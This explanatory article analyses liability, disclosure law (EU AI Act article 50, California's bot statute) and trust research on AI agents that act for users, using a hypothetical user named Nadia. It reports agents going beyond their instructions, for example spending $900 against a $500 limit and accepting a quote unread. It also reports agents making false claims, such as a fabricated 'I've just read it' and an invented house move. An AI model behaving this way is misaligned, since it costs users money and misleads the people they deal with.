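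Financial-services attorneys expect disputes, and told Law360 in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that agents could test the limits of consumer protection law. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining the banks' liability policies. The new terms mostly concern access to bank accounts, so they may not apply to Nadia, whose agent had a card number but no login to her bank.

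### What the AI companies accept

AI companies use their terms similarly. Google, for example, makes users responsible for Gemini's actions. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 capped the company's total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, someone who used an agent for free could recover at most $100 of a $900 loss, even if she proved that the company was at fault. Courts don't always enforce these caps against consumers, and the caps are especially open to challenge in Europe because of its rules on unfair terms.

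These terms don't affect what Nadia owes the hotel, because the hotel is not a party to them. Under UNCITRAL's guide, other law governs her claims against the agent's provider.

Goodwin considers this dispute between user and provider the real unsettled risk. It expects courts to decide case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Nadia's claim is strong by that standard. If the app had a field labeled "maximum price", she entered $500 and the app spent $900, the product didn't do what the company said it would. She could sue for breach of contract or complain to a consumer regulator about misleading advertising. If she had only written "somewhere cheap", her claim would be much weaker.

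Product liability law is unlikely to help her. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products sold from December 9, 2026. But it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for overpaying for a hotel room. American courts generally refuse to let buyers sue in tort for a purely financial loss from a defective product.

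### Where should the loss fall?

The usual argument for making the user pay is that she chose the agent, gave it her card and enjoys the convenience when it works. She can also set its limits and read the confirmations, and would have less reason to do so if other people always covered her losses. She seems a better person to bear the loss than the hotel, which did nothing wrong and may have turned another guest away. This is a good argument for holding her to the contract, but not for denying her a claim against the company whose software ignored her instructions.

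A New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Only the provider can repair the fault, and it can spread the cost across bookings. If one booking in a thousand went $400 over the limit, covering the excess would cost 40 cents per booking. The model that best followed instructions in Liu's tests broke its outer limit roughly one time in a hundred. At that rate, the cost would be $4 per booking, which would give the provider a strong reason to improve the software.

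Deciding what counts as an instruction is difficult. Providers would reasonably refuse to insure every vague request, and users who regretted a purchase would be tempted to claim they had set a stricter limit than they did. Making the provider pay only when the agent broke a limit the user had recorded in advance would avoid most of these disputes. But it would also give providers a reason not to offer such limits, unless the law required them to.

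Merchants already bear many losses from disputed card payments, and they can reduce these losses cheaply. For example, a hotel could show the cancellation terms to the user herself, as Goodwin recommends, or allow an hour for corrections. Large hotel chains can also negotiate for agent platforms to cover their losses. A guesthouse with six rooms doesn't have that bargaining power, and it may stop accepting bookings from agents if it has to refund every guest whose software overspent.

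Banks have the least to do with the error. The panel heard that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. It then can't tell whether a $900 purchase was a mistake, so making it pay would do little to prevent such mistakes. Making the bank pay makes more sense if it receives the shopper's limit with the payment request and still approves a payment over that limit. It also makes more sense for theft, because banks have long experience detecting it and Congress has already limited the customer's share of the loss.

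For Nadia's booking, the fairest result is probably that the hotel keeps its $900 and the provider repays what she lost because the agent didn't follow her instructions, which is $400 if she uses the room and $900 if she can't use it and the hotel won't take it back. Under present law she has a reasonable claim to that money, but she may have to overcome a liability cap and an arbitration clause to get it, and the sum would barely pay for an hour or two of a lawyer's time.

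## Does the law require telling people that a reply was automated?

The decorator could not tell from the reply "Yes, $2,400 works, please start Monday" that a program had written it. If he and Nadia lived in Lyon, then under EU law he should now be told. In the United States, a private person who doesn't disclose that a reply was automated probably breaks no disclosure law, and California's statute applies only to senders who intend to deceive.

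### What article 50(1) requires

Of the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act, article 50(1) matters most for agents. As published in the European Commission's *Article 50*, it requires providers to design AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" (human beings) so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it.

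The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on July 20, explain how the Commission interprets the article. They do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But Belitz, a lawyer at Bird & Bird who analyzed an earlier draft for Conventus Law, expected national authorities to follow the guidelines closely and to have to justify any departure.

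The guidelines define an interaction as an exchange in which the person and the system can each respond to the other. A single email and its answer are enough. The interaction is direct if the software itself delivers its words. A traditional out-of-office message doesn't count because it doesn't use AI, and neither do exchanges between programs whose output isn't meant to reach a person.

Nadia's agent therefore interacted directly with the decorator and with the host who invited her to dinner. Its click on the subscription page probably falls outside article 50(1), because only a server received it. Whether the service can hold Nadia to its terms may depend on whether it knew that software was clicking, but the article doesn't require the agent to disclose that.

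Providers don't have to give notice if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. In its guidelines, the European Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and adds that people who know AI agents exist don't necessarily recognize one when it writes to them. A message from Nadia's own address, signed with her name, falls well short of that standard. "Iris, Nadia's assistant" would not be enough either, because the Commission rejects vague references to an "assistant", which could be a person. "Iris, Nadia's AI assistant" is much better, if the decorator notices it.

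The recipient has to receive the notice by the first interaction. The guidelines give the example of an email from an AI agent with an AI label at the top. One prominent notice is usually enough for each new person, so the agent needn't repeat it in every message. A sentence in the provider's terms of use is not enough, and neither is a hidden mark that only software can read.

Article 50(2) also requires providers to add such hidden marks to AI-generated text. Systems already on the market in August had until December 2, 2026 to comply. The marks may help someone check later where a message came from, but the decorator won't see them when he opens his mail.

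### What changed between May and July

The European Commission (2026) had published a draft of the guidelines in May. The draft covered AI agents "designed to interact" with the people who instruct them and potentially with others, and it already included the labeled email. The final version covers any agent *capable* of such interaction, and lists making bookings, managing correspondence and concluding contracts as examples. It also adds a requirement that agents disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting", in addition to the fact that they are AI.

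The Commission also became stricter about direct questions. In May it encouraged providers to make their systems disclose that they were AI when asked, and in July it made this a requirement. If the decorator writes, "Is this really you, Nadia?", the agent should tell him that it is an AI, even if Nadia has instructed it not to.

These additions go further than the text of Article 50(1) of the Act, which covers systems "intended" to interact with people. Two lawyers at Stibbe point out in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* that "capable" is a wider standard. The difference hardly matters in Nadia's case, because her agent's maker advertises that it answers mail, but it matters more for an agent built to fill in spreadsheets that turns out to be able to send email.

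The duty to name the user has less support in the text, since the article only entitles people to know that they are dealing with AI. The Commission justifies the duty by saying that people need to know who delegated authority and who is accountable. But the common law has long allowed a human agent to buy for a principal without revealing that there is one. Developers assemble building plots this way so that the last owner doesn't triple the price. Nadia might want quotes from five decorators without giving any of them her name. The Act's wording would let her agent write, "I'm an AI agent looking for a price on a hall," but the guidelines would require it to name her too. A court could well decide that the Commission asked for too much.

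A label naming Nadia would also address Mik's objection that the other party can't trust an agent they haven't noticed, but it wouldn't show how much she had allowed the agent to spend.

### Who answers for Nadia's message?

If the agent writes to the decorator without a notice, the company that provides the agent is responsible under article 50(1), not Nadia. Under the Act, a deployer is someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless they use it for a purely personal, non-professional activity. Nadia is having her own hall painted, so she is not a deployer.

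Suppose instead that Nadia runs a design studio and the hall belongs to the studio. She is now a deployer, but the provider still has the duty to inform the decorator. A deployer's duties under article 50 concern emotion recognition, sorting people by biometric data, deepfakes, and text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so they don't cover an email about a hall. If Nadia were the studio's employee and used the agent on its instructions, the studio would be the deployer.

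Other laws can still apply to business use. EU consumer law prohibits traders from misleading consumers, so the studio would have to be careful if its agent sold furniture to private customers while posing as a member of staff.

Nadia could become a provider if she had an agent built and put it to work under the studio's name. The Act exempts much open-source AI from its other rules, but not from article 50. People who publish only components, such as a model or a software library, owe no duty under the article, so someone who assembles an agent from those parts may be the only possible provider. The Commission's examples involve companies and public bodies, and it is unclear whether a hobbyist who builds an agent for her own inbox is also a provider. The exclusion for personal use may not help her, because it removes only the obligations of deployers.

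A provider might offer Nadia a setting that removes the label. That would be risky for the provider, because article 50(1) requires it to make sure that people are informed, whoever the user is. Nadia would not breach article 50(1) by choosing the setting.

The Act can also apply to companies outside the EU if people use their system's output there. Suppose Nadia lives in Chicago and uses Muse, which Meta launched in the United States, to write to a guesthouse in Lyon. According to the guidelines, incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU shouldn't by itself make the Act apply to a provider that hasn't offered its system there. But Meta presents Muse as an agent that books travel, so it would have trouble arguing that it couldn't foresee a message to a French guesthouse.

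### A draft that Nadia read and sent

Article 50(1) doesn't cover a message if a person stands between the AI and the recipient. One example in the guidelines is customer service staff who use AI to help them write. A reply that Nadia's software drafted, and that she read and sent, also needs no notice under this article.

The May draft said little more than that, but the European Commission added in the final version that providers can't escape the duty merely because a human *could* have stepped in. AI-generated parts of an exchange require disclosure unless people "properly reviewed and sent" them as the main participants in the conversation. Nadia's standing rule that her agent may accept quotes under $3,000 therefore doesn't count as reviewing the decorator's message.

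The Stibbe lawyers think a person must really assess the AI's suggestion, and that just copying and pasting it isn't enough. They compare this with the EU's data protection rule on automated decisions, where a token human check doesn't count either. But they see a limit to the comparison, because the data protection rule is about who made the decision, while article 50(1) is about who is on the other end of the conversation. On that view, Nadia might not need to study a two-line reply for long. If she reads "Yes, $2,400 works" and sends it, the decorator is in conversation with her.

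A user who taps "Allow" without opening the text hasn't reviewed it. A cautious provider could keep the label on any message whose full text the user hadn't opened, though opening a message doesn't prove that the user read it.

### Who enforces it

A provider that breaks article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit. Anyone, including the decorator, can complain to a regulator if they think a provider has broken the rule.

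In the EU, which regulator supervises an agent depends on who made its model. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose developer also made the general-purpose model they run on, which would include Google's and OpenAI's agents. National authorities supervise most others, such as a start-up's agent built on another company's model.

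On August 6, four days after the rules took effect, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not appointed its national supervisor. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* acknowledged that enforcement would depend on countries appointing authorities and giving them enough resources. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, already explains the duty to local providers in *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*. It recommends repeating the notice several times during use, which is more than the Commission usually expects.

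### California's bot statute

Unlike article 50(1), California's disclosure law, in force since July 2019, applies to the person who uses the bot. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity". The ban applies only if the user also aims to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. A user who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

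Schwartz (2019), a lawyer writing in the year the law took effect, thought practitioners would quickly notice its many limits. Nadia would benefit from nearly all of them. If she never considered whether the decorator would mistake the agent for her, she had no intent to mislead him. Even if she told the agent to pose as her, its message was true, because she was willing to pay $2,400 for the job. The law would come closer to applying if she had told the agent to pose as her and invent a rival quote of $1,900.

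The definitions in section 17940 also narrow the law in Nadia's favor. A bot is an automated online account whose actions are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person". Nadia still writes some of her own mail, so her account may not count. "Online" means appearing on a public-facing website or application. A private email probably doesn't qualify, though a reply posted publicly on a marketplace might. A dinner invitation would fall outside the law in any case, because it involves no sale or vote.

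The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended these sections. It passed the Assembly, but a committee held it in August 2025, and the legislative session has since ended.

### Other US laws

The state laws that followed mostly protect consumers from businesses. Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose this if the customer clearly asks. A Maine law passed the same year prohibits using a chatbot in trade in a way that might lead a reasonable consumer to mistake it for a human, unless the business gives notice. Nadia is the consumer in her dealings with the decorator, so neither law would require her agent to identify itself to him. If her design studio used the agent to sell to private customers, both could apply.

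Private users need to be more careful if their agent makes phone calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts artificial-voice calls to mobile phones, whether individuals or companies make them. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Act. The caller generally needs the other person's consent, and federal rules require the call to begin by identifying who is responsible for it. A decorator who gave Nadia his number to discuss the job has probably consented to a call about it. But if her agent rang twenty decorators' mobiles to collect quotes, some might object, and the Act lets people sue for $500 per unlawful call. These rules would require the agent to give Nadia's name, but not necessarily to say that it is AI.

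### Does hiding the agent affect the contract?

Suppose the decorator learns on Sunday that software wrote Nadia's reply, and he wants to cancel. A provider that breaches article 50(1) can be fined, but the article doesn't make a contract void. He would need a ground in ordinary contract law, most obviously misrepresentation.

Silence alone will rarely count as a false statement. Under section 161 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, it can if a person knows that speaking up would correct the other side's mistake about a basic assumption of the deal, and good faith requires it. The decorator correctly assumed that there was a hall to paint and a customer who would pay. Who typed the reply matters much less, much as it would if Nadia's husband had answered from her account with her permission.

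The position is different if the agent lies. Suppose the decorator asks, "Have you read my note about the damp yourself? I won't start otherwise," and the agent replies, "Yes, I've just read it." Agents do make false claims like this, as one did in Anthropic's market when it invented a house move. The decorator made clear that the answer mattered to him and accepted the job because of it, so he can probably cancel if the statement counts as Nadia's, as with the false answer about the wallpaper. He must show that the lie led him to agree, which would be harder if he had never cared who read the note and only wanted to take a better-paid job on Monday.

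Only the decorator can use this ground. Nadia can't escape the contract by pointing out that her own agent deceived him.

In some European countries, including Germany, silence can count as deception when a person had a legal duty to speak. The decorator might argue that article 50(1) created such a duty. But the provider owes that duty, not Nadia, so the decorator would still have to explain why the provider's failure should count against her.

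### Counterparts who refuse to deal with agents

The decorator has a better argument if he said in advance that he doesn't accept automated bookings. A person who makes an offer can decide who may accept it and how. If his quote says, "Please confirm personally, I don't take bookings from bots," a yes from Nadia's agent doesn't meet his condition, and he can treat the job as unconfirmed.

In the English case *Said v Butt* (1920), a known refusal prevented a contract from forming. Said, a theater critic, had fallen out with the management of a London theater, which refused to sell him a ticket for a first night. A friend bought one for him without saying who it was for, and the theater's managing director turned Said away at the door. The judge held that Said had no contract with the theater, because it would not have sold him the ticket had it known. Later courts have read the case narrowly.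 It also concerned a customer the theater didn't want, while the decorator is happy with Nadia and objects only to her software. But both the theater and the decorator had said no beforehand, and the theater wasn't told that the ticket was for Said, just as the decorator wasn't told that the yes came from software.

Nadia probably can't rely on the decorator's condition to get out of the job herself if he learns about the agent and writes back, "Never mind, see you Monday." The condition was there for his benefit. In *Manchester Diocesan Council v Commercial and General Investments* (1969), an English judge let a seller waive an acceptance procedure it had set, because the change did not harm the buyer. Until the decorator waives the condition, Nadia has a fair argument that no contract exists.

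Large websites publish such refusals in their terms. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has barred AI agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay gives permission. Amazon can still do the same after the Perplexity ruling. A user whose agent poses as an ordinary browser may be breaking her contract with such a site, even if her purchase from an independent seller there is valid. The site would struggle to prove much financial loss from one order for a $30 lamp, but it can cancel the order or close her account.

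## Apart from the law, do people deserve to know?

Even if Nadia broke no disclosure law, her decorator might feel misled when he learns that software accepted his quote. He didn't know that the software had chosen the words or that Nadia hadn't read them. If she had read and approved a draft, he would have been wrong only about who chose the words.

Most of the research is about who chose the words in a message, but for someone deciding whether to keep Monday free, it matters more whether Nadia has read it.

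### What people infer from a reply

If a friend writes Nadia three thoughtful paragraphs about her new job, she learns that he spent part of his evening thinking about her. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) explains this with signaling theory, which holds that a signal is more credible when it is harder to send. AI makes a thoughtful message easy to produce and hard to verify. Similarly, a yes from Nadia is normally evidence that she looked at the price, thought about Monday and made up her mind. If the reply was automated, the decorator still draws that conclusion, and it's false even if every word of the message is true.

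People also decide how much effort to make, and how much to confide, based on who they think will read their message. The decorator may spend twenty minutes explaining the damp in the hall because he thinks Nadia will read it, and a friend may mention her divorce for the same reason. A label on the agent's answer comes too late for the message they have already sent, but it lets them decide what to write next, or whether to phone instead.

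The most practical argument for disclosure is that people need to know whether the user considered a yes. They can't quite learn that from a label such as "AI-generated", which could apply whether Nadia dictated the reply's substance and let software tidy the grammar, she decided last week to accept any quote under $3,000, or the agent guessed. The decorator would find "Nadia hasn't seen this yet" far more useful.

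### Secretaries, templates and responsibility

Secretaries have always written letters for their employers to sign, and nobody announces a template. People cite this as an argument against disclosure, and it is a good precedent for not saying who chose the words, but not for staying silent when nobody read them. A secretary who signed for an absent employer traditionally wrote "p.p." beside the signature, and some letters ended with "dictated but not read", which many recipients thought rude. Templates are usually easy to recognize. And when a secretary answers the decorator, a person has at least read his message and might notice that he sounds worried about the damp.

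If Nadia stands by everything her agent sends, the other person loses nothing by not knowing that an agent wrote it, as long as she can make good on what it said. If the agent agrees to meet a colleague at three and she turns up at three, he has what he wanted. But the decorator would rather know the truth before he turns away another customer than have a claim against Nadia afterwards. She also can't stand by an expression of sympathy that she never felt.

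Labels may also be unfair to people who rely on AI to say exactly what they mean, such as those who write in a second language or have dyslexia, because readers may think less of them for it. That is a serious objection to labeling drafts. It has less force against labeling replies sent without the user reading them, because readers have a fair reason to care that the user was absent.

### Amy Ingram and Google Duplex

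People were arguing about this well before today's agents. In 2014 a New York company called x.ai began offering an assistant that arranged meetings by email. Users copied in "Amy Ingram" or "Andrew Ingram", whose initials, A.I., were a hint, and the assistant wrote to the other guests in friendly full sentences. Many took Amy for a person, and the company's founder, Dennis Mortensen, said that some had asked her out. A rival assistant wrote as "Clara". In 2016 Bloomberg reported that human workers were checking many of these assistants' emails, so a guest who realized she was writing to software could still be wrong to assume that no stranger would see her messages.

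Google Duplex caused a much louder dispute. In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of the system phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. Its voice included "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered gave no sign of realizing they were talking to software. The audience laughed, but critics, including the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, were appalled. Within days Google promised that Duplex would identify itself, and in demonstrations that summer it said the calls came from an automated booking service.

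The salon lost little, since it got a real customer and the receptionist would have taken the booking from anybody. Google's engineers also had a reason for the hesitations, because an "um" signals that the system is still working on its answer. But an "um" also makes a listener believe that a person is thinking, and the receptionist never had the chance to speak to the system as she would to a machine. Nadia's agent produces the same belief without sound effects, because its messages carry her address and signature.

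The New York Times reported in 2019 that about a quarter of Duplex calls began with a human caller. An announcement can therefore also mislead people if they take it to mean that no human is on the line.

### What does a label cost?

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) is the best-known research on what happens when people admit to using AI. Trust fell in all 13 of its experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers who had used it 20% less. Adding that a person had reviewed the AI's output didn't help. People who often used AI themselves reacted similarly.

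None of those examples is a personal reply. A later experiment came closer. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, published in 2026, asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director fired a coworker. Half saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. The others saw only a loading symbol. Those who knew about ChatGPT trusted him less, with d = 0.46. (The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.)

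They also rated him as less typical, less committed to his job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think readers first react that "this isn't how people do this", which leads them to doubt his effort and sincerity. If so, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes ordinary. But they measured those three impressions without varying them separately, so the experiment can't establish the order. It also concerned a stranger, whereas Nadia's colleagues have years of other evidence about her.

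Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman studied a friendlier message, an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they surveyed 1,158 full-time workers in the United States, each of whom saw one of eight versions. The email came either from the participant or from a supervisor, and AI had either touched it up or written most of it. When AI had done little, 83% considered the supervisor sincere, compared with 40% to 52% when it had done most of the writing, according to CORDIS's *Should AI write your work emails*. Although readers thought less of managers who relied heavily on AI, they still found the emails professional and effective, and most said they were comfortable with supervisors using AI this way.

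### Earlier studies of suggested replies and borrowed words

Two studies from 2023 suggested that using AI to write messages might not in itself put people off. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy question by text. They gave some participants, chosen at random, Google's "smart replies", short suggested answers that a user sends with a tap. These participants sent about one message in seven that way. The more smart replies a person actually used, the more cooperative their partner found them, probably because the suggestions were so cheerful. But the more the partner suspected a person of using smart replies, the worse they rated that person.

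Partners were poor at guessing, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use of the software. Suspicion was also correlated with dislike, but the dislike may have come first, since someone who found a partner cold may have blamed the software.

In the other study, Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei asked 208 adults to imagine writing to an old friend, for instance about feeling burned out, and then showed them the friend's reply. People liked the reply less if the friend had used AI to help write it. But they reacted in much the same way to help from another person, according to Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023). They seem to have minded that the friend hadn't made the effort alone.

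Later work supports both ideas and removes some of the doubt about cause. In November 2024, Zhu and Molnar showed 647 Americans an email from "Alex", either a thank-you note from a friend, feedback from a colleague or one of two job applications. They told some participants that Alex had written every word, and others that a chatbot had generated the whole message. The second group had a much worse impression of Alex (d = 1.69). Because participants were assigned to the groups at random, what they were told must have caused the difference.

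Zhu and Molnar then repeated the experiment with 654 new participants and different messages, including texts apologizing for a canceled dinner. People who knew about the chatbot thought the sender had made less effort and the words reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that those two beliefs explained the whole penalty.

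### Replies that nobody read

In nearly all of this research, the sender at least asked for the message. A 2026 experiment, *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, comes closest to an automated reply. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people an email or social media post from somebody called JT that argued for remote work. They then told each reader that JT had written it alone, that JT had used AI to help refine it, or that an AI tool had written it "without any assistance or oversight by JT".

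| Who wrote the work email | Average trust in JT, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 |
| AI alone, without JT's oversight | 4.11 |

The small gap between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The drop to the last row is large (d of about 1.1). For social media posts, even AI help lowered trust.

At work, readers forgave JT for using AI as an editor but not for having it do the job. That is hard to reconcile with Schilke and Reimann's finding that human review doesn't restore trust. The difference in wording may explain the conflict. Sahebi and colleagues told readers that AI had helped JT "refine and present their thoughts", which makes clear that the thoughts were JT's. A reader can't tell that from a note that someone reviewed the AI's work.

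JT's email still differs from Nadia's in important ways. JT gave an opinion and promised nothing, and readers rated JT's character without having to decide whether to turn away another customer. An automated reply could well damage trust more than these figures suggest, because JT presumably knew that the email existed.

Disclosure could also reduce trust less if the agent writes under its own name. In her notes on *The transparency dilemma*, Glessmer (2025) highlights the claim that people trust a person who uses AI even less than an AI system that does the same task alone, because they can't tell what the person did and what the AI did. On that reasoning, signing as "Iris, Nadia's AI assistant" might reduce trust in Nadia less than adding an AI label under her own signature, but these experiments didn't compare the two.

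### Tell them, or hope they don't find out?

If telling people that AI wrote a message makes them trust the user less, the user may prefer to say nothing, and recipients rarely suspect it. A third group in Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, who weren't told how Alex had written the email, liked Alex as much as the group who knew a person had written it (d = 0.07). Even when the researchers raised the possibility of AI, participants' ratings implied that they thought it only about 19% likely. Yet 46% of the same participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. On average, they guessed that only 34% of their friends, relatives and close colleagues had ever done so. Frequent users were no more suspicious than anyone else, according to the University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive*.

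Having someone else reveal that you used AI damages trust more than disclosing it yourself, though. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the use of AI. Long (2025), in *The disclosure dilemma*, found something similar among 1,500 readers of public health messages. When readers learned at the start that AI had written a message, they found it less credible and remembered 17% less of it, but they kept their trust in the institution that sent it. When they learned afterwards, they trusted the institution much less.

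These experiments compare the damage from owning up with the damage from exposure, but they don't measure how likely exposure is, which a user who cares only about her reputation also needs to know. Suppose Nadia loses one unit of a colleague's trust if she tells him and two if he finds out. She then does better on average by staying silent, as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. The chance is probably below that for a single email to a stranger. But if each automated reply carries a 1% chance of exposing her, a colleague who receives 200 of them has an 87% chance of finding out. Agents also make revealing mistakes, such as answering a long message four seconds after it arrives or, as in Anthropic's market, inventing a house move.

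Whether it is *fair* for Nadia to stay silent depends on whether her colleague would be right to think less of her message if he knew how it was produced. If he would think less of a perfectly good meeting time because software chose it, he is being unreasonable, and she does him little wrong by not mentioning it. But he would be right to think less of her praise if she never looked at his work, so her silence there keeps him from something he has good reason to want to know.

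People say they favor openness. Participants in Sahebi and colleagues' study rated the importance of disclosing AI help with writing at 5.4 out of 7 on average. They also predicted that a disclosure wouldn't make them think worse of a text, but readers who learned that AI alone had written JT's email clearly thought worse of JT. Zoe Purcell and colleagues found that the preference for openness depends on how the question is asked. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that British adults who rated open and secret use side by side preferred open use, by 3.41 to 2.72 out of 5. When American adults saw only one or the other, open use scored 57 out of 100 and secret use 54, a gap that could be chance. The data are from 2021 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. But a real recipient also sees only one version, so a sender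 who discloses AI use may get little credit for not having hidden it.

### A meeting time, a salary, praise and condolences

Suppose a colleague asks whether Tuesday at three suits Nadia, and her agent checks the calendar and says yes. He wants her to be there and doesn't care how much thought she gave it. People generally seem to agree. They criticized using AI to organize schedules far less than using it for love letters, according to the University of Kent's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*. The comparison with a secretary works well here, and so does the argument that Nadia is responsible for the result. The agent needn't announce itself unless the colleague is about to book a flight based on its answer.

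A salary is different. Suppose Nadia is hiring for her design studio, and a candidate asks whether she can raise the offer from $58,000 to $62,000. The agent replies, "Yes, we can do $62,000," and the candidate resigns from her old job that afternoon. The candidate cares whether somebody with power over the budget decided, not whether the message was warm. A secretary would have asked Nadia first, so that precedent doesn't apply, and Nadia's willingness to answer for the message doesn't help the candidate much if the studio can't afford the extra $4,000. A label might make the candidate trust the offer less, and she would be right to. She deserves to know that an agent made the offer before she resigns, and it would be better still if the agent waited for Nadia.

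Praise raises the opposite problem, because it has no practical consequences. Suppose Nadia's agent notices that a colleague's product has launched and writes, "Brilliant work, I was so impressed," though Nadia hasn't heard about the launch. The message is honest but nearly worthless if it's labeled as the agent's, and if it isn't, the colleague will wrongly believe that Nadia was impressed. Neither version is worth sending, so the agent should tell Nadia about the launch and let her decide whether to write.

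The same reasoning applies to condolences, where the stakes are higher. In February 2023, after a shooting at Michigan State University, administrators at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students about the need to care for one another. A line at the bottom credited ChatGPT. Students were outraged, the college apologized, and two of the deans involved temporarily stepped back from their duties. Perhaps nobody would have known if the administrators had left the line out, so this looks like a clear case of people being punished for honest labeling.

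But the students had a point. They had taken the email as a sign that the college's leaders had stopped to think about them, and the label was evidence that they hadn't. A person who can't find the words for a grieving friend may still use a draft, much as people read several sympathy cards, choose one with a verse that fits and sign it. If Nadia chooses an AI draft in the same way, she needn't label it, but if her agent sends condolences automatically, she hasn't even chosen the message.

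### What workplaces do

Employees often don't disclose that they used AI. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, 57% of employees who used AI said they had hidden it and presented its output as their own. This figure covers reports and code as well as messages.

The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* reports no consensus on whether employers should leave disclosure to each employee or require it of everybody. If disclosure is voluntary, the most honest employees bear the loss of trust. A compulsory rule spreads that loss evenly only if people obey it, and Schilke and Reimann warn that it needs strong enforcement. They suggested using AI detectors, which Glessmer calls questionable. Employers have better evidence about agents than about drafts, because an agent's log shows what it sent and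 whether anyone opened the message before it went out.

Professional bodies have tended to tie disclosure to what the recipient needs. The American Bar Association advised lawyers in 2024 that they must tell a client about their use of generative AI if the client asks, or if its output will influence a significant decision in the case. It didn't ask for a label on every email. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) stresses that a teacher who writes to parents speaks for the school and is accountable for any assessment in the message. That accountability is a reason for the teacher to read the message, whether or not it carries an AI label.

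Common medical-records software now drafts answers to patients' messages, so hospitals have had to decide on a large scale whether to tell patients. The New York Times reported in 2024 that UC San Diego Health told patients when a doctor had reviewed and edited an automatically generated message, while some other large hospital systems chose not to. California requires disclosure of such messages but exempts any that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed.

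Whether people are told depends largely on product defaults, since most users never change them. For years Apple's phones have added "Sent from my iPhone" to emails unless the user deletes it. The line began as advertising, but people came to accept it as an excuse for short answers and typos. The writing assistants in Gmail and Outlook have generally left no visible trace in the finished email, which seems reasonable when the user has read the draft.

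The out-of-office message is a better model for agents. It is openly automatic, and hardly anyone thinks less of a colleague for using one. It doesn't imply that anybody has read the incoming email, and it usually gives the date when somebody will. An employer could have every agent on its system add a similar line, such as "Sent by Nadia's AI agent. She hasn't read this yet." If everyone's agent did so, the line would seem less unusual, and it should then reduce trust less if Schilke and Reimann are right that people react to what seems unusual. A colleague could ignore the line under a yes to a routine meeting, but would know to call Nadia before canceling a client to attend.

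## How can a user limit what an agent may promise?

Nadia's $2,000 rule for decorators and her $500 limit for the hotel both failed because her agent ignored them and nobody else knew they existed. She could also have used controls that act later, such as a pause before the agent commits her, a warning in the message, or a check by the company that handles the payment.

### Instructions and spending limits

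An instruction works only if the model follows it, and Liu's tests showed that models sometimes don't. Nadia gets more protection from a limit that the model can't override. If she gives the agent a virtual card number with a $500 limit, a $900 charge will fail.

A card limit restricts payments, though, not promises. It wouldn't have stopped the email to the decorator, who expects to be paid after painting the hall. To prevent that email, Nadia would have to let the agent save drafts but not send them.

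An instruction also covers only what it mentions. Someone who asks for a vacation under $3,000 "has approved a budget, not every choice the agent makes", according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026). Goodwin's lawyers advise payment platforms to record the type of purchase, the amount, the permitted sellers, the timing and how much discretion the agent has over points the user left open. Nadia could have written, "Book a refundable room near the conference for up to $500 in total, including taxes. If you can't find one, ask me." Her last sentence matters most because it tells the agent what to do if it can't carry out the rest of the instruction.

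### When does an agent stop to ask?

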